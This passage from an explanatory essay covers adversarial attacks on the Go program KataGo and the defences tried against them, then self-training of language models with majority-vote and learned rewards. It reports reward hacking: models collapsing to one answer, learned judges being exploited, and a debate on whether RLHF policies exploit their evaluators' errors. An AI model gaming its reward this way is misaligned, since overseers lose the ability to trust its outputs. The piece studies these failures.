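The example is artificial. With D = 10 there are only 11 endings, so a program that never visited the same ending twice would find the best one almost immediately. Orseau and Munos note that their bounds do not cover such programs. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) tests a different search method on the same game and cautions that the result does not make that method better in games with an opponent. Nobody has shown that KataGo's ring positions have this structure. The proof shows only that a guarantee in the limit does not imply good play at a large but finite number of visits.

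The guarantee also applies to a search from one fixed position, whereas an adversary can steer the game towards positions that need more search. Wang and colleagues compared 25 games that the older adversary won against shallower searches with 25 that the final adversary won against 10 million visits. An average of 6.4 moves separated KataGo's last chance to win from the capture of the ring in the older adversary's games, compared with 8.4 in the final adversary's, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect the threat. Wang and colleagues think the final adversary learned to favour such positions by training against deeper searches.

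## Attempts to repair Go agents

Deeper search does not reliably correct KataGo's misjudgement of rings, so a repair has to change the network or its training. KataGo's developers and outside researchers have tried adding ring positions to the training data, training against a succession of adversaries, and replacing the convolutional network. The original cyclic adversary won few or no games against the resulting programs, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

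### KataGo's training on ring positions

Wu began the first repair in December 2022, and since then a small share of the self-play games in KataGo's main training run has started from ring positions. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, reports that the first positions were hand-written imitations of the cyclic adversary's strategy and that 0.08% of games began from them. Online Go players then found other kinds of ring position, and as these were added to the training, the share rose to a few tenths of a per cent.

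A seeded game starts with a ring that ordinary self-play would seldom produce. The game corrects the value network only if one copy of KataGo captures the ring. Otherwise, the result reinforces the wrong estimate. So the starting positions presumably have to be close enough to the capture for KataGo's search to find it.

The retrained networks resisted the original attack well. Wang and colleagues' adversary lost all 50 games against one of them, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move. The researchers then trained the adversary further against a network from May 2023, and the adversary won 47% of its games when that network used 4,096 visits. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, concludes that the cyclic exploit is harder to remove than the passing exploit.

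### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much training on ring positions. To find a different kind of exploit, they started from an early version of the cyclic adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. They trained it against the December 2023 network, increasing the network's search from 4 to 512 visits per move.

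The new adversary won 91% of games against this KataGo network playing at 512 visits. The researchers estimate that the network is already superhuman at 64 visits. Training the adversary took 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

The attack exploits a sequence in which KataGo gives away two stones. Suppose KataGo has one stone in an enemy area and adds a second beside it, and the adversary captures both with a single stone. KataGo could normally capture that stone in return, but this would leave it with one stone again and restore the whole board to its position before KataGo added the second. The rule against repeating a position forbids the move. The adversary can then use its next turn to give a dead group a second eye.

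*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' website, follows one such game. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when the gift was harmless. After move 263 the adversary had an eye at the top of the board, so any further gift there would save its whole group. KataGo made one there at move 344, and a similar gift on the left side at move 366 decided the game.

The error is strange because KataGo trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids. The gift would not have helped KataGo even if the recapture had been legal. After the researchers reported the attack, Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged these positions.

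Search protects KataGo from the gift attack much better than from the cyclic one. Pelrine, playing by hand, carried out the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit. Several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones.

Tseng and colleagues used a faulty proxy themselves when training this adversary. They stopped each training game after 900 moves and scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to prolong games with ko fights, and 59% of games reached the limit. The researchers worried that it would learn to stall in positions that were winning if scored early but losing if played out. Counting games that reached the limit as losses reduced their share to 22%. The share fell to zero only when the researchers made the penalty larger than the one for the heaviest normal defeat.

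### New ring attacks

Training on ring positions did not remove the cyclic weakness either. Tseng and colleagues took the adversary from the May 2023 attack and trained it for another 1,098 processor-days against a series of newer KataGo networks. The adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training left fewer ways to attack, so the adversary had to specialise.

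In February 2024, Wu added positions from the ring and gift adversaries to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the ring adversary won 3% of its games at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits.

The researchers then took the adversary from the May 2023 attack and trained it against the May 2024 network for just 293 processor-days. It learned to induce larger, oblong rings, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its results were still improving when they stopped training because of the cost.

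This large-ring adversary also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained against that network. The error it exploits was therefore present before the February update, which fixed the known attacks but not this error.

The large-ring attack is also easier for a person to carry out. According to *Positional adversarial training*, Pelrine failed more than 20 times with the narrower attack before he beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. With the large-ring attack, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

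Tseng and colleagues say that defeating this defence took 8% as much compute as creating it. They appear to count all of KataGo's training after December 2022, about 18,400 processor-days, although nearly all of that was ordinary self-play. If seeded games made up 0.3% of the total and took as much compute as other games, the defence itself used about 55 processor-days. More adversarial training might have worked better, and their second experiment devoted a much larger share of its training to it.

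### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In iterated adversarial training, Tseng and colleagues first trained the undefended KataGo network to beat the original cyclic adversary. They then trained the adversary to beat the new network, and repeated both steps for nine rounds. During each defence phase, the network played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The network learns less from each game this way than from games that start from chosen ring positions, but the method doesn't require the Go expertise to choose those positions.

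With 256 visits, each new network soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it trained on, though it rarely won all of them. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries. The training window held games from every round, so the networks avoided the forgetting that can occur when old positions drop out of the data.

The ninth-round network still lost 59% of games to the ninth-round adversary at 4,096 visits, and 42% at 65,536. That adversary had trained through all the earlier rounds, an advantage that an outside attacker might not have. The researchers therefore trained two more adversaries without access to the intermediate networks.

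The first of these won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the compute used for the defended network. It exploits bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. The joint is normally a strong connection because if the opponent plays on one empty point, the player can connect by playing on the other. *Iterated adversarial training* describes a game in which the network formed its first bamboo joint at move 24 and had a large ring by move 102.

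The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens to split one of the joints. The network connects the joint, which leaves the ring with one liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring on its next move. The network could have escaped by capturing one of the adversary's many stones that had only one liberty left.

The second adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits. It passes for its first few moves, then builds a ring. When it plays Black, this works only because a KataGo setting keeps White from passing in reply and winning immediately on komi.

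At 4,096 visits, however, the two adversaries won only 4% and 5% of their games. The defence therefore worked well against outside attackers with this much training when KataGo searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues caution that training the adversaries for longer could change this. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

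The defended network was also weaker at ordinary Go. When both networks used 4,096 visits, it lost 66% of its games against the undefended network it started from. The adversarial games may not be the only reason, because the researchers also turned off several features of KataGo's normal self-play to simplify the experiment.

### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

To test whether convolution contributes to the errors, as Wu conjectured, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches of 2 by 2 points. Each layer can combine information from any patch. They kept KataGo's inputs, outputs and general training method, and trained the transformer only on its own self-play games so that it could not copy errors from a convolutional network's games.

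Training the program took 563 processor-days. The researchers estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when it uses 32,768 visits per move, and their web page *Vision transformer* describes it as just short of superhuman at that setting. It won two of three games against professionals.

Without retraining, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After about 409 more processor-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, still by capturing rings. A human expert could also reproduce this attack. The transformer even misjudged ring positions on an 11 by 11 board, where no two points are very far apart.

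The weakness does not require convolution, but the choice of network may still have some effect. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that combining convolutional and transformer layers cut the cyclic adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91% in tests based on 24 games with ring patterns. But an existing adversary's low success rate is weak evidence of how a network would do against one retrained to beat it.

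The transformer also had far less training than KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper one would solve the problem. They think self-play is the likely cause because all the vulnerable programs seem to use it, but they acknowledge that the cause could be deep learning more generally. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the transformer also learned from self-play.

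### The cost of attack

The table compares the attacks by total training compute, including the compute used to train any older adversary that the attack started from. The fourth column gives this total as a share of the compute used to train the program under attack. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the original KataGo network took about 21,700 processor-days to train. This is higher than earlier estimates, so the original attack's share is 10% here instead of 14%.

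| Program under attack | Adversary | Processor-days | Share of program's compute | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 2,223 | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 3,378 | 13% | 47% at 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1,865 | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Narrow cyclic | 4,476 | 13% | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 |
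| KataGo, May 2024 | Large-ring | 3,671 | 9% | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 |
| Ninth-round network | Ninth-round | 7,337 | 26% | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 |
| Ninth-round network | Bamboo-joint | 1,401 | 5% | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 |
| Ninth-round network | Passing at the start | 2,434 | 9% | 91% at 512, 5% at 4,096 |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 2,632 | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

*Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' summary of the work, says that the new attacks took more compute than attacks on an undefended KataGo. The table supports this for deep search. The large-ring adversary took 65% more compute to train than the original cyclic adversary and won less often at 4,096 visits. As a share of KataGo's own training compute, the amount hardly changed, because KataGo's total had almost doubled by May 2024. An attacker who already had the May 2023 adversary would also need much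 less compute than the amount in the table, since the last stage of training took only 293 processor-days.

Total compute is less informative for the transformer. A copy of any program wins half its games against the original, so an attacker can always reach a 50% win rate by repeating the program's training with the same compute. The transformer's adversary used more than four times that much, so this result does not show that the transformer can be exploited with little compute.

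Tseng and colleagues also use a test that does not depend on how much compute an attack takes. A Go program fails if it loses games that an ordinary player could consistently win by taking over for a few moves. Every program in the table fails. Against the ring attacks, an amateur could usually capture the stones inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring.

### Why the defences generalise badly

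A person who knows how to stop one ring attack can stop nearly all of them, but KataGo's networks seem to learn each variant separately. Over the nine rounds, the adversary's stones inside the ring formed a small living group, then a very large group, later a shape with one or more ko fights, and finally a small diamond. These changes hardly affect how difficult the position is for a human, but each new adversary that succeeded beat a network that had already trained on the earlier shapes. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks do not learn to represent rings as a general feature, even from many examples in which a ring decides the game.

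Their second explanation is that the defended networks trained against too few kinds of attack. The nine attack phases took 5,114 processor-days, compared with 282 for the nine defence phases, so the researchers stopped some attack phases early to save compute. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight had trained only against networks using at most 32 visits, so the next defences trained against weak opponents.

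More compute would not guarantee more varied attacks, because the attack an adversary finds depends heavily on the network it starts training from. One adversary started from the undefended KataGo network, which plays Go very well, but made no progress against that network in 50 million training steps. The bamboo-joint adversary kept features of the early adversary it started from, and stopped improving although stronger attacks existed.

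In the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, one commenter suggested that the new attacks may work by keeping the disaster too many moves away for the network to detect. Wu replied that the bamboo-joint attack and the attack on the transformer are still ring attacks. Both could be true, since some adversaries seem to use ring positions where the danger appears late.

Tseng and colleagues propose that researchers could find more efficient ways to produce varied attacks, or design training methods that generalise from a few examples. A method called MADRID may help with the first. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), it searches directly for situations that an agent handles badly, without training an adversary.

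Tseng and colleagues also suggest a defence that keeps changing, though they have not tested one. All their adversaries trained against programs that stayed the same during each phase, so an attacker could repeat a winning trick until it worked reliably. A program that learned from its losses as they happened would be a harder target.

### Archived starting positions

Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit, a variant of AlphaZero, starts self-play games from an archive of positions instead of always from the beginning. Wu's seeded games do the same with a hand-picked archive.

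Starting self-play games from archived positions could correct errors in positions that self-play otherwise reaches too rarely to learn from. In the noughts-and-crosses experiment by Grupen and colleagues, starting games from random positions removed the worst value errors. Go has far too many positions to cover this way, so the choice of archive matters. Large rings are so rare in ordinary play that an archive sampled evenly from self-play would probably supply no more of them than Wu's seeded games already do.

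An archive that favours positions where the network is uncertain would not necessarily help, because KataGo is usually confident when it misjudges rings. Adding positions from games against adversaries would help, but someone would first have to train the adversaries.

Training from varied starting positions is practical in Go. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* trained for several months on games that began from many 9 by 9 positions from various datasets. The release notes describe it as much stronger on that board than KataGo's main networks. This is evidence about strength in ordinary play, and a network can become stronger while keeping a weakness that only an adversary exploits.

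### Populations of opponents

In population training, an agent faces many different opponents instead of copies of itself. One approach, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a set of policies. At each step it trains a new policy to do as well as possible against a mixture of the existing ones, then adds it to the set. In DeepMind's league for the video game StarCraft II, some agents train only to find weaknesses in the main agents.

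Such a system could in principle discover the ring exploit. An agent rewarded for beating KataGo can learn to surround its rings, even if it plays badly in general. Once that agent joins the population, KataGo has to learn to defend against the attack and keeps facing it in later training. Tseng and colleagues name PSRO and DeepNash as possible routes to a robust Go program, but they tested neither. DeepNash approximates equilibrium play in Stratego, a board game whose game tree is 10^175 times larger than that of Go.

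The iterated training resembles training against a small population of adversaries, and it shows how much computation a larger population would need. Each attack phase took about 570 processor-days on average. At that rate, 100 different attacks would take about 57,000 processor-days, more than the roughly 41,500 that KataGo's entire training had used by May 2024. The attacks would also need to differ from one another. All nine adversaries in the iterated training used rings, so the defended networks had no adversarial games from which to learn about gifts.

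Another method, MAESTRO, chooses the opponent and the environment together. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes it as a way to train robust agents for two-player settings, where an opponent may expose a weakness only in certain situations. For Go, this would mean choosing both an adversary and a starting position, combining population training with archived starts.

### KataGo networks since May 2024

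No one appears to have published a test of a KataGo network newer than May 2024 against a freshly trained adversary. KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks with a larger design that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because doing so would have required substantial changes to their software.

KataGo's release notes from July 2024 to May 2026 do not mention any test against ring, gift or other adversarial attacks. The most recent, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), adds experimental support for training transformers. An earlier release added an optional feature for analysing games. If a user follows a line of play until KataGo finds a move it had missed, the program can use that discovery when the user returns to an earlier position. This may help with blind spots during analysis, but it relies on someone leading KataGo to the move.

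KataGo has since released transformer networks for general use. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger analysis at about the same speed and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. It gives no results on ring positions. The new networks are far stronger than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained, but that transformer's defeats mean that the design alone is no reason to expect immunity.

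## Self-play in which the reward itself is learned

In KataGo's training, the rules of Go determine the result of every game, so the reward is exact even when the value network is wrong. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, also learns a model of the game to search in, but that model is still trained on real rewards. Some methods for training language models go further and have the model grade its own answers, so the training uses no outside results.

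### MuZero's learned model

When AlphaZero's search considers a move, it uses the rules to work out the next position. MuZero's search has no access to the rules. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe the three functions that it learns instead:

- The representation function h converts the real state s into a latent state z = h(s), a list of numbers with no fixed meaning.
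- The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the next latent state and the reward: (z′, u) = g(z, a).
- The prediction function f gives a policy and a value for a latent state: (p, v) = f(z).

To look five actions ahead, the search applies g five times. Only the starting state is real, and everything after it is a prediction.

Each training example is a stretch of real play. MuZero starts from the real state, applies g to the actions that the agent actually took, and compares its predictions at each step with three targets. The reward's target is the real reward. The policy's target is the search's visit distribution, as in AlphaZero. The value's target combines the real rewards of the next n steps with the search's own estimate, V, of what comes after them:

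r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Real rewards therefore directly correct the reward function and partly correct the value function. No target requires a latent state to match the real position it represents.

These corrections cover only the action sequences the agent has played. As in AlphaZero's self-play, an error can persist if it leads the agent to avoid a sequence. Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero can also be wrong about the reward and about where an action leads.

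Even an unlimited search would not necessarily correct MuZero's mistakes, because the search only approaches the best play according to the learned model and never reaches an exact result from the rules of the game.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar actions

He, Moerland and colleagues trained 20 to 30 MuZero agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the real task gave.

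MuZero's model predicted the agent's own style of play almost exactly over a few steps, but less accurately over longer stretches of up to ten steps. The researchers then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other tasks. The less likely MuZero was to play a sequence, the larger the model's error. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave inaccurate estimates of how good the agent's later, better policies were. If the model does not rate a better policy more highly, a deeper search using that model will not find it.

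The researchers ran the search with and without the policy's priors to see how these errors affect planning. They replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the results depended on the model alone. Without the priors, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than the same search using the real rules. With the priors, it improved on the policy's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. Measurements in Cart Pole suggest that the priors help by keeping the search on actions whose rewards the model predicts more accurately.

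A low prior therefore has different effects in the two systems. In KataGo, it can keep the search from finding a refutation, though visiting the move would lead to a real position. In MuZero, visiting an unlikely action may return a predicted reward that has never been checked against real play. Suppose an agent's usual actions earn 5, as the model predicts, but the model predicts 8 for an unfamiliar sequence that really earns 0. An unrestricted search will choose that sequence.

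None of the three tasks has an opponent, so the results do not show how exploitable MuZero would be at Go. In all three tasks, the full system, including its value network, also played substantially better with search than without it.

### Majority-vote rewards

MuZero's reward function at least has real rewards as its target. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a language model on maths problems without using the correct answers. Their loop has four steps:

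1. The current model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. The most common final answer to each problem becomes its label.
3. Every solution that ends in that answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. One update makes the rewarded solutions more likely, and the loop starts again with the updated model.

Voting is a sensible starting point because a model's most common answer is usually more likely to be right than a single answer. But the reward measures only agreement. If 14 of the 32 solutions give the answer 12 and the other 18 give various different numbers, those 14 earn the reward even if the correct answer is 15.

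The researchers used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on problems from outside the training sets. Its peak score was about twice its score before training. On two of the three training sets, this roughly matched the peak from training on the correct answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the final score from training on the correct answers, and then collapsed.

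The self-assigned reward jumped at about the time accuracy collapsed, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The model now wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This policy maximises the reward because identical answers always agree.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that, after 846 steps of majority-vote training, answered 0 to two science questions, one about a sugar solution and the other about the top speed of a wheel. The model could still solve both problems, since its written reasoning contained the correct results, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k. But all its solutions to each question ended in 0, so they received the full reward regardless of whether that answer was correct.

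He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same pattern in a smaller model. The voting reward kept rising while the model's accuracy on test problems and the accuracy of the rewards both fell. They varied four training settings, and nearly every version eventually got worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

They also tested four rewards based on the model's confidence instead of a vote, and some of these failed in other ways. One was the probability of the whole solution, the product of its token probabilities. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, while 100 tokens at 0.95 each give 0.006, so the model learned to write very short solutions. Two others measured the average certainty per token, and the model learned to repeat predictable text.

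### Why wrong votes can still help

The simplest analysis looks at one problem at a time. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal update changes p to

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the probability of a majority answer rises from 0.40 to 0.64. If the penalty is measured from the latest model in each round, the probability rises to 0.83 in the second round and 0.93 in the third. Each step of real training makes only part of this change, but it strengthens the majority answer whether or not that answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also states that majority-vote training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1.

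*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an experiment in which the accuracy of the vote itself rose from 66.4% to 85.2% on a set of maths problems. Training could hardly raise accuracy above that of the original vote if problems did not affect one another. The paper explains the rise by looking at the whole batch of problems behind each update.

Each problem contributes a gradient, the direction in which it would change the network's weights, and the update is the sum of these gradients. In the batches that Wilson and colleagues measured, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. One wrong label therefore does little damage, and many do serious damage only if their errors push the weights in a common direction.

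For example, suppose a batch has 256 problems, and each contributes a gradient of length 1. In one model, Wilson and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.022 between the correct gradients of different problems. With that value, the correct gradients add up to an update of length about 41. Suppose also that 64 labels are wrong, and each adds an error of length 1 at right angles to the correct update. The total length of the errors is about √64, or 8, if their directions are unrelated, but 64 if they all point the same way, which is longer than the correct update.

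In all five models tested, majority-vote updates pointed in the same direction as updates from correct answers, within measurement error. Flipping up to 30% of the correct labels at random did not change the direction, but flipping the same share by a common rule that targeted the longest correct and shortest incorrect solutions did. A learned reward model also gave a less accurate direction, because it favours the same kinds of answer on every problem.

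An experiment by He, Zuo and colleagues is consistent with this account. They trained a model on 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong. The model soon answered all of them wrongly, with growing confidence, yet its accuracy on other problems improved.

The account explains the early gains better than the long run. Training on correct answers still ended ahead, even though the updates were similar at each point. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where problems share errors, and a model that answers 0 to everything is an extreme case. Once the model starts to favour one answer everywhere, voting rewards the same mistake on every problem in the batch.

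### Delaying the collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues gave every run 600 updates and varied only the number of training problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. With a small set, the model soon settles on one answer to each problem. All its solutions to a problem then earn the same reward, so the rewards no longer favour one solution over another. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that large sets keep supplying problems on which the model's answers still differ, until giving the same answer to every problem becomes the easiest way to make them agree.

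One remedy tried on DAPO was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. This worked with only 1% of the data, but it relies on correct answers from outside the loop. Another remedy, training on the easiest third of the problems, delayed the collapse.

The third remedy was to label every problem using the starting model's votes and keep those labels fixed. Training became much more stable and reached a similar accuracy, although many of the labels were presumably wrong. The fixed labels differ from problem to problem, so a model cannot earn the full reward by giving the same answer to everything. When the labels come from the current model's votes instead, they change along with its mistakes.

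*Co-rewarding* (2025) adds rephrased versions of each question and compares the answers. Its voting accuracy stayed stable on three models where the accuracy of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. Comparing answers across phrasings makes some errors less likely to be rewarded, but the answers still agree when the model makes the same mistake on each version.

### R-Zero

In these experiments, people still supplied the problems. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one language model and no problems. One copy, the Challenger, writes maths questions, and the other, the Solver, answers them.

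The Challenger trains first, while the Solver stays fixed. The Solver answers each new question ten times, and p is the share of answers that match the most common one. The Challenger's reward is

1 − 2|p − 0.5|

minus a penalty for writing similar questions. A question on which five of the ten answers agree earns 1 before the penalty, and one on which nine agree earns 0.2. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the program keeps those on which three to seven answers agree. The Solver trains on these, with its own majority answers as labels, and the cycle repeats.

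The Challenger's reward is also a proxy. An ambiguous question with no correct answer can split the Solver's answers as evenly as a difficult but clear one. The filter removes questions with very low agreement, which Huang and colleagues point out are often badly posed. An ambiguous question with two popular answers could still pass.

Huang and colleagues tracked a Solver with 4 billion parameters over four rounds of 15 updates each. They also tested a version in which one model played both roles. A label counts as correct here if it matches the answer given by Gemini, Google's language model.

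| Solver updates | Maths score, two models | Correct labels, two models | Maths score, one model | Correct labels, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 30 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 45 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 60 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

With two models, the score kept rising until the third round, although about half the labels were wrong by then, and fell in the fourth. In a separate check with GPT-4o as the judge, label accuracy was higher but also fell over the first three rounds, from 79% to 69% and then 63%. One reason is that the questions became harder. When GPT-4o graded the first-round Solver's answers, 59% were correct on the first round's questions but only 47% on the third's.

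Wrong labels do not fully explain the decline. A Solver with 0.6 billion parameters began to get worse after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the larger one kept improving until 48.8% were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose diversity or amplify its biases. Larger models took longer to decline, but every size they tested eventually did.

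*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps the same loop but shows the Challenger human-written examples and mixes human tasks into the Solver's training. Like early stopping, this brings outside information back into the loop.

### Answers checked by a program

Some self-play loops use a program to check answers. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the same language model writes and solves coding tasks. When a task asks for a program's output on a given input, running the program gives the correct answer. The model can still choose unhelpful tasks, but it cannot make a wrong output count as correct by agreeing with itself.

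He, Zuo and colleagues list other problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find. A program can test a proposed integral numerically at several points, and the proof checker Lean can verify every step of a formal proof. They argue that such checks scale better than votes because the checks' reliability does not fall as the model changes.

Their own experiment does not directly test this claim. It used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, but the reward came from the language model's judgement of its own solutions. These judgements became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, and later partly recovered. The true accuracy of the solutions rose throughout. The experiment therefore shows that a learned judge can work when checking is easy, but not that a program would avoid the long-run decline.

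A reliable check also does not guarantee higher scores on other tasks. In Huang and colleagues' main comparison, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.6 on seven maths benchmarks before training, 46.4 after Absolute Zero and 49.9 after R-Zero. Absolute Zero trains on code, so maths benchmarks may favour R-Zero. The comparison also uses R-Zero after 45 updates, just before this model's decline.

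A program that grades answers can check only what someone has specified. If a function is supposed to return the largest number in a list, and the tests use only [1, 2, 3] and [4, 9], a function that returns the last number passes both tests but is wrong. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the original question. When a program compares only final answers, a solution with faulty reasoning can earn the full reward.

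Even when rewards are checked exactly, self-play can miss some kinds of situations. KataGo's self-play seldom produced large rings of stones, which left it weak at handling them. A coding loop could have the same weakness if its model rarely writes a certain kind of task.

### Does a trained system attack its evaluator?

In RLHF, the reward model is the evaluator of the system being trained. Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the studies of KataGo's exploits, and his colleagues at the research organisation FAR AI argue that such a system acts as its evaluator's adversary. But Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a trained policy need not search for inputs that fool its evaluator.

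Gleave's argument requires that the overseer has errors, that those errors earn reward, and that training can reach them. It does not require the system to intend any deception. The Go results support the first premise, because KataGo kept serious errors even after developers trained it against known attacks. *Beyond the Board* suggests that robustness will be even harder to achieve in settings more complicated than Go.

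The Go results are weaker evidence that ordinary training would lead a model to exploit an overseer's errors. The adversaries trained only to beat KataGo, whereas a language model in RLHF starts from useful behaviour and usually has a KL penalty to keep it close to that behaviour. The gold-model experiment is closer to ordinary training, and its gold score fell even though no one had set out to attack the reward model.

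Turner's argument depends on a distinction between what training rewards and what the trained policy tries to do. Training strengthens behaviour that the policy has already produced. If the policy never produces an answer that exploits an error in the evaluator, it gets no reward from that error and does not learn to look for similar ones. Training with an evaluator that has many errors could therefore still produce a useful policy, provided that the policy rarely encounters them during training.

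Several results fit this argument. Majority-vote training improved accuracy for hundreds of updates even though its evaluator was often wrong, and runs on small sets of problems did not collapse. MuZero's priors kept its search on actions that its model predicted well. In the gold-model experiment, the larger of the two language models did not exploit the reward model any sooner than the smaller one did.

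The collapse to a single answer shows the limits of this protection. Nothing in those experiments indicates that the language model searched for a flaw in the vote, but repeated updates still led it to one. Turner could be right about the policy's aims and Gleave about the effect of training. But the collapse is imperfect evidence about a separate overseer, because the votes came from the same model and changed with it. Training was much more stable when the votes were fixed.

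The two arguments differ more clearly about what happens after training. A policy that has learned to seek high scores might look for errors in an evaluator it wasn't trained against, while one that has only learned particular habits would repeat them. Researchers could test this by training a policy against one evaluator, replacing that evaluator with one that has different known errors, and checking whether the policy finds them without further training. The experiments on majority voting and R-Zero measured accuracy during training and did not include such a test.
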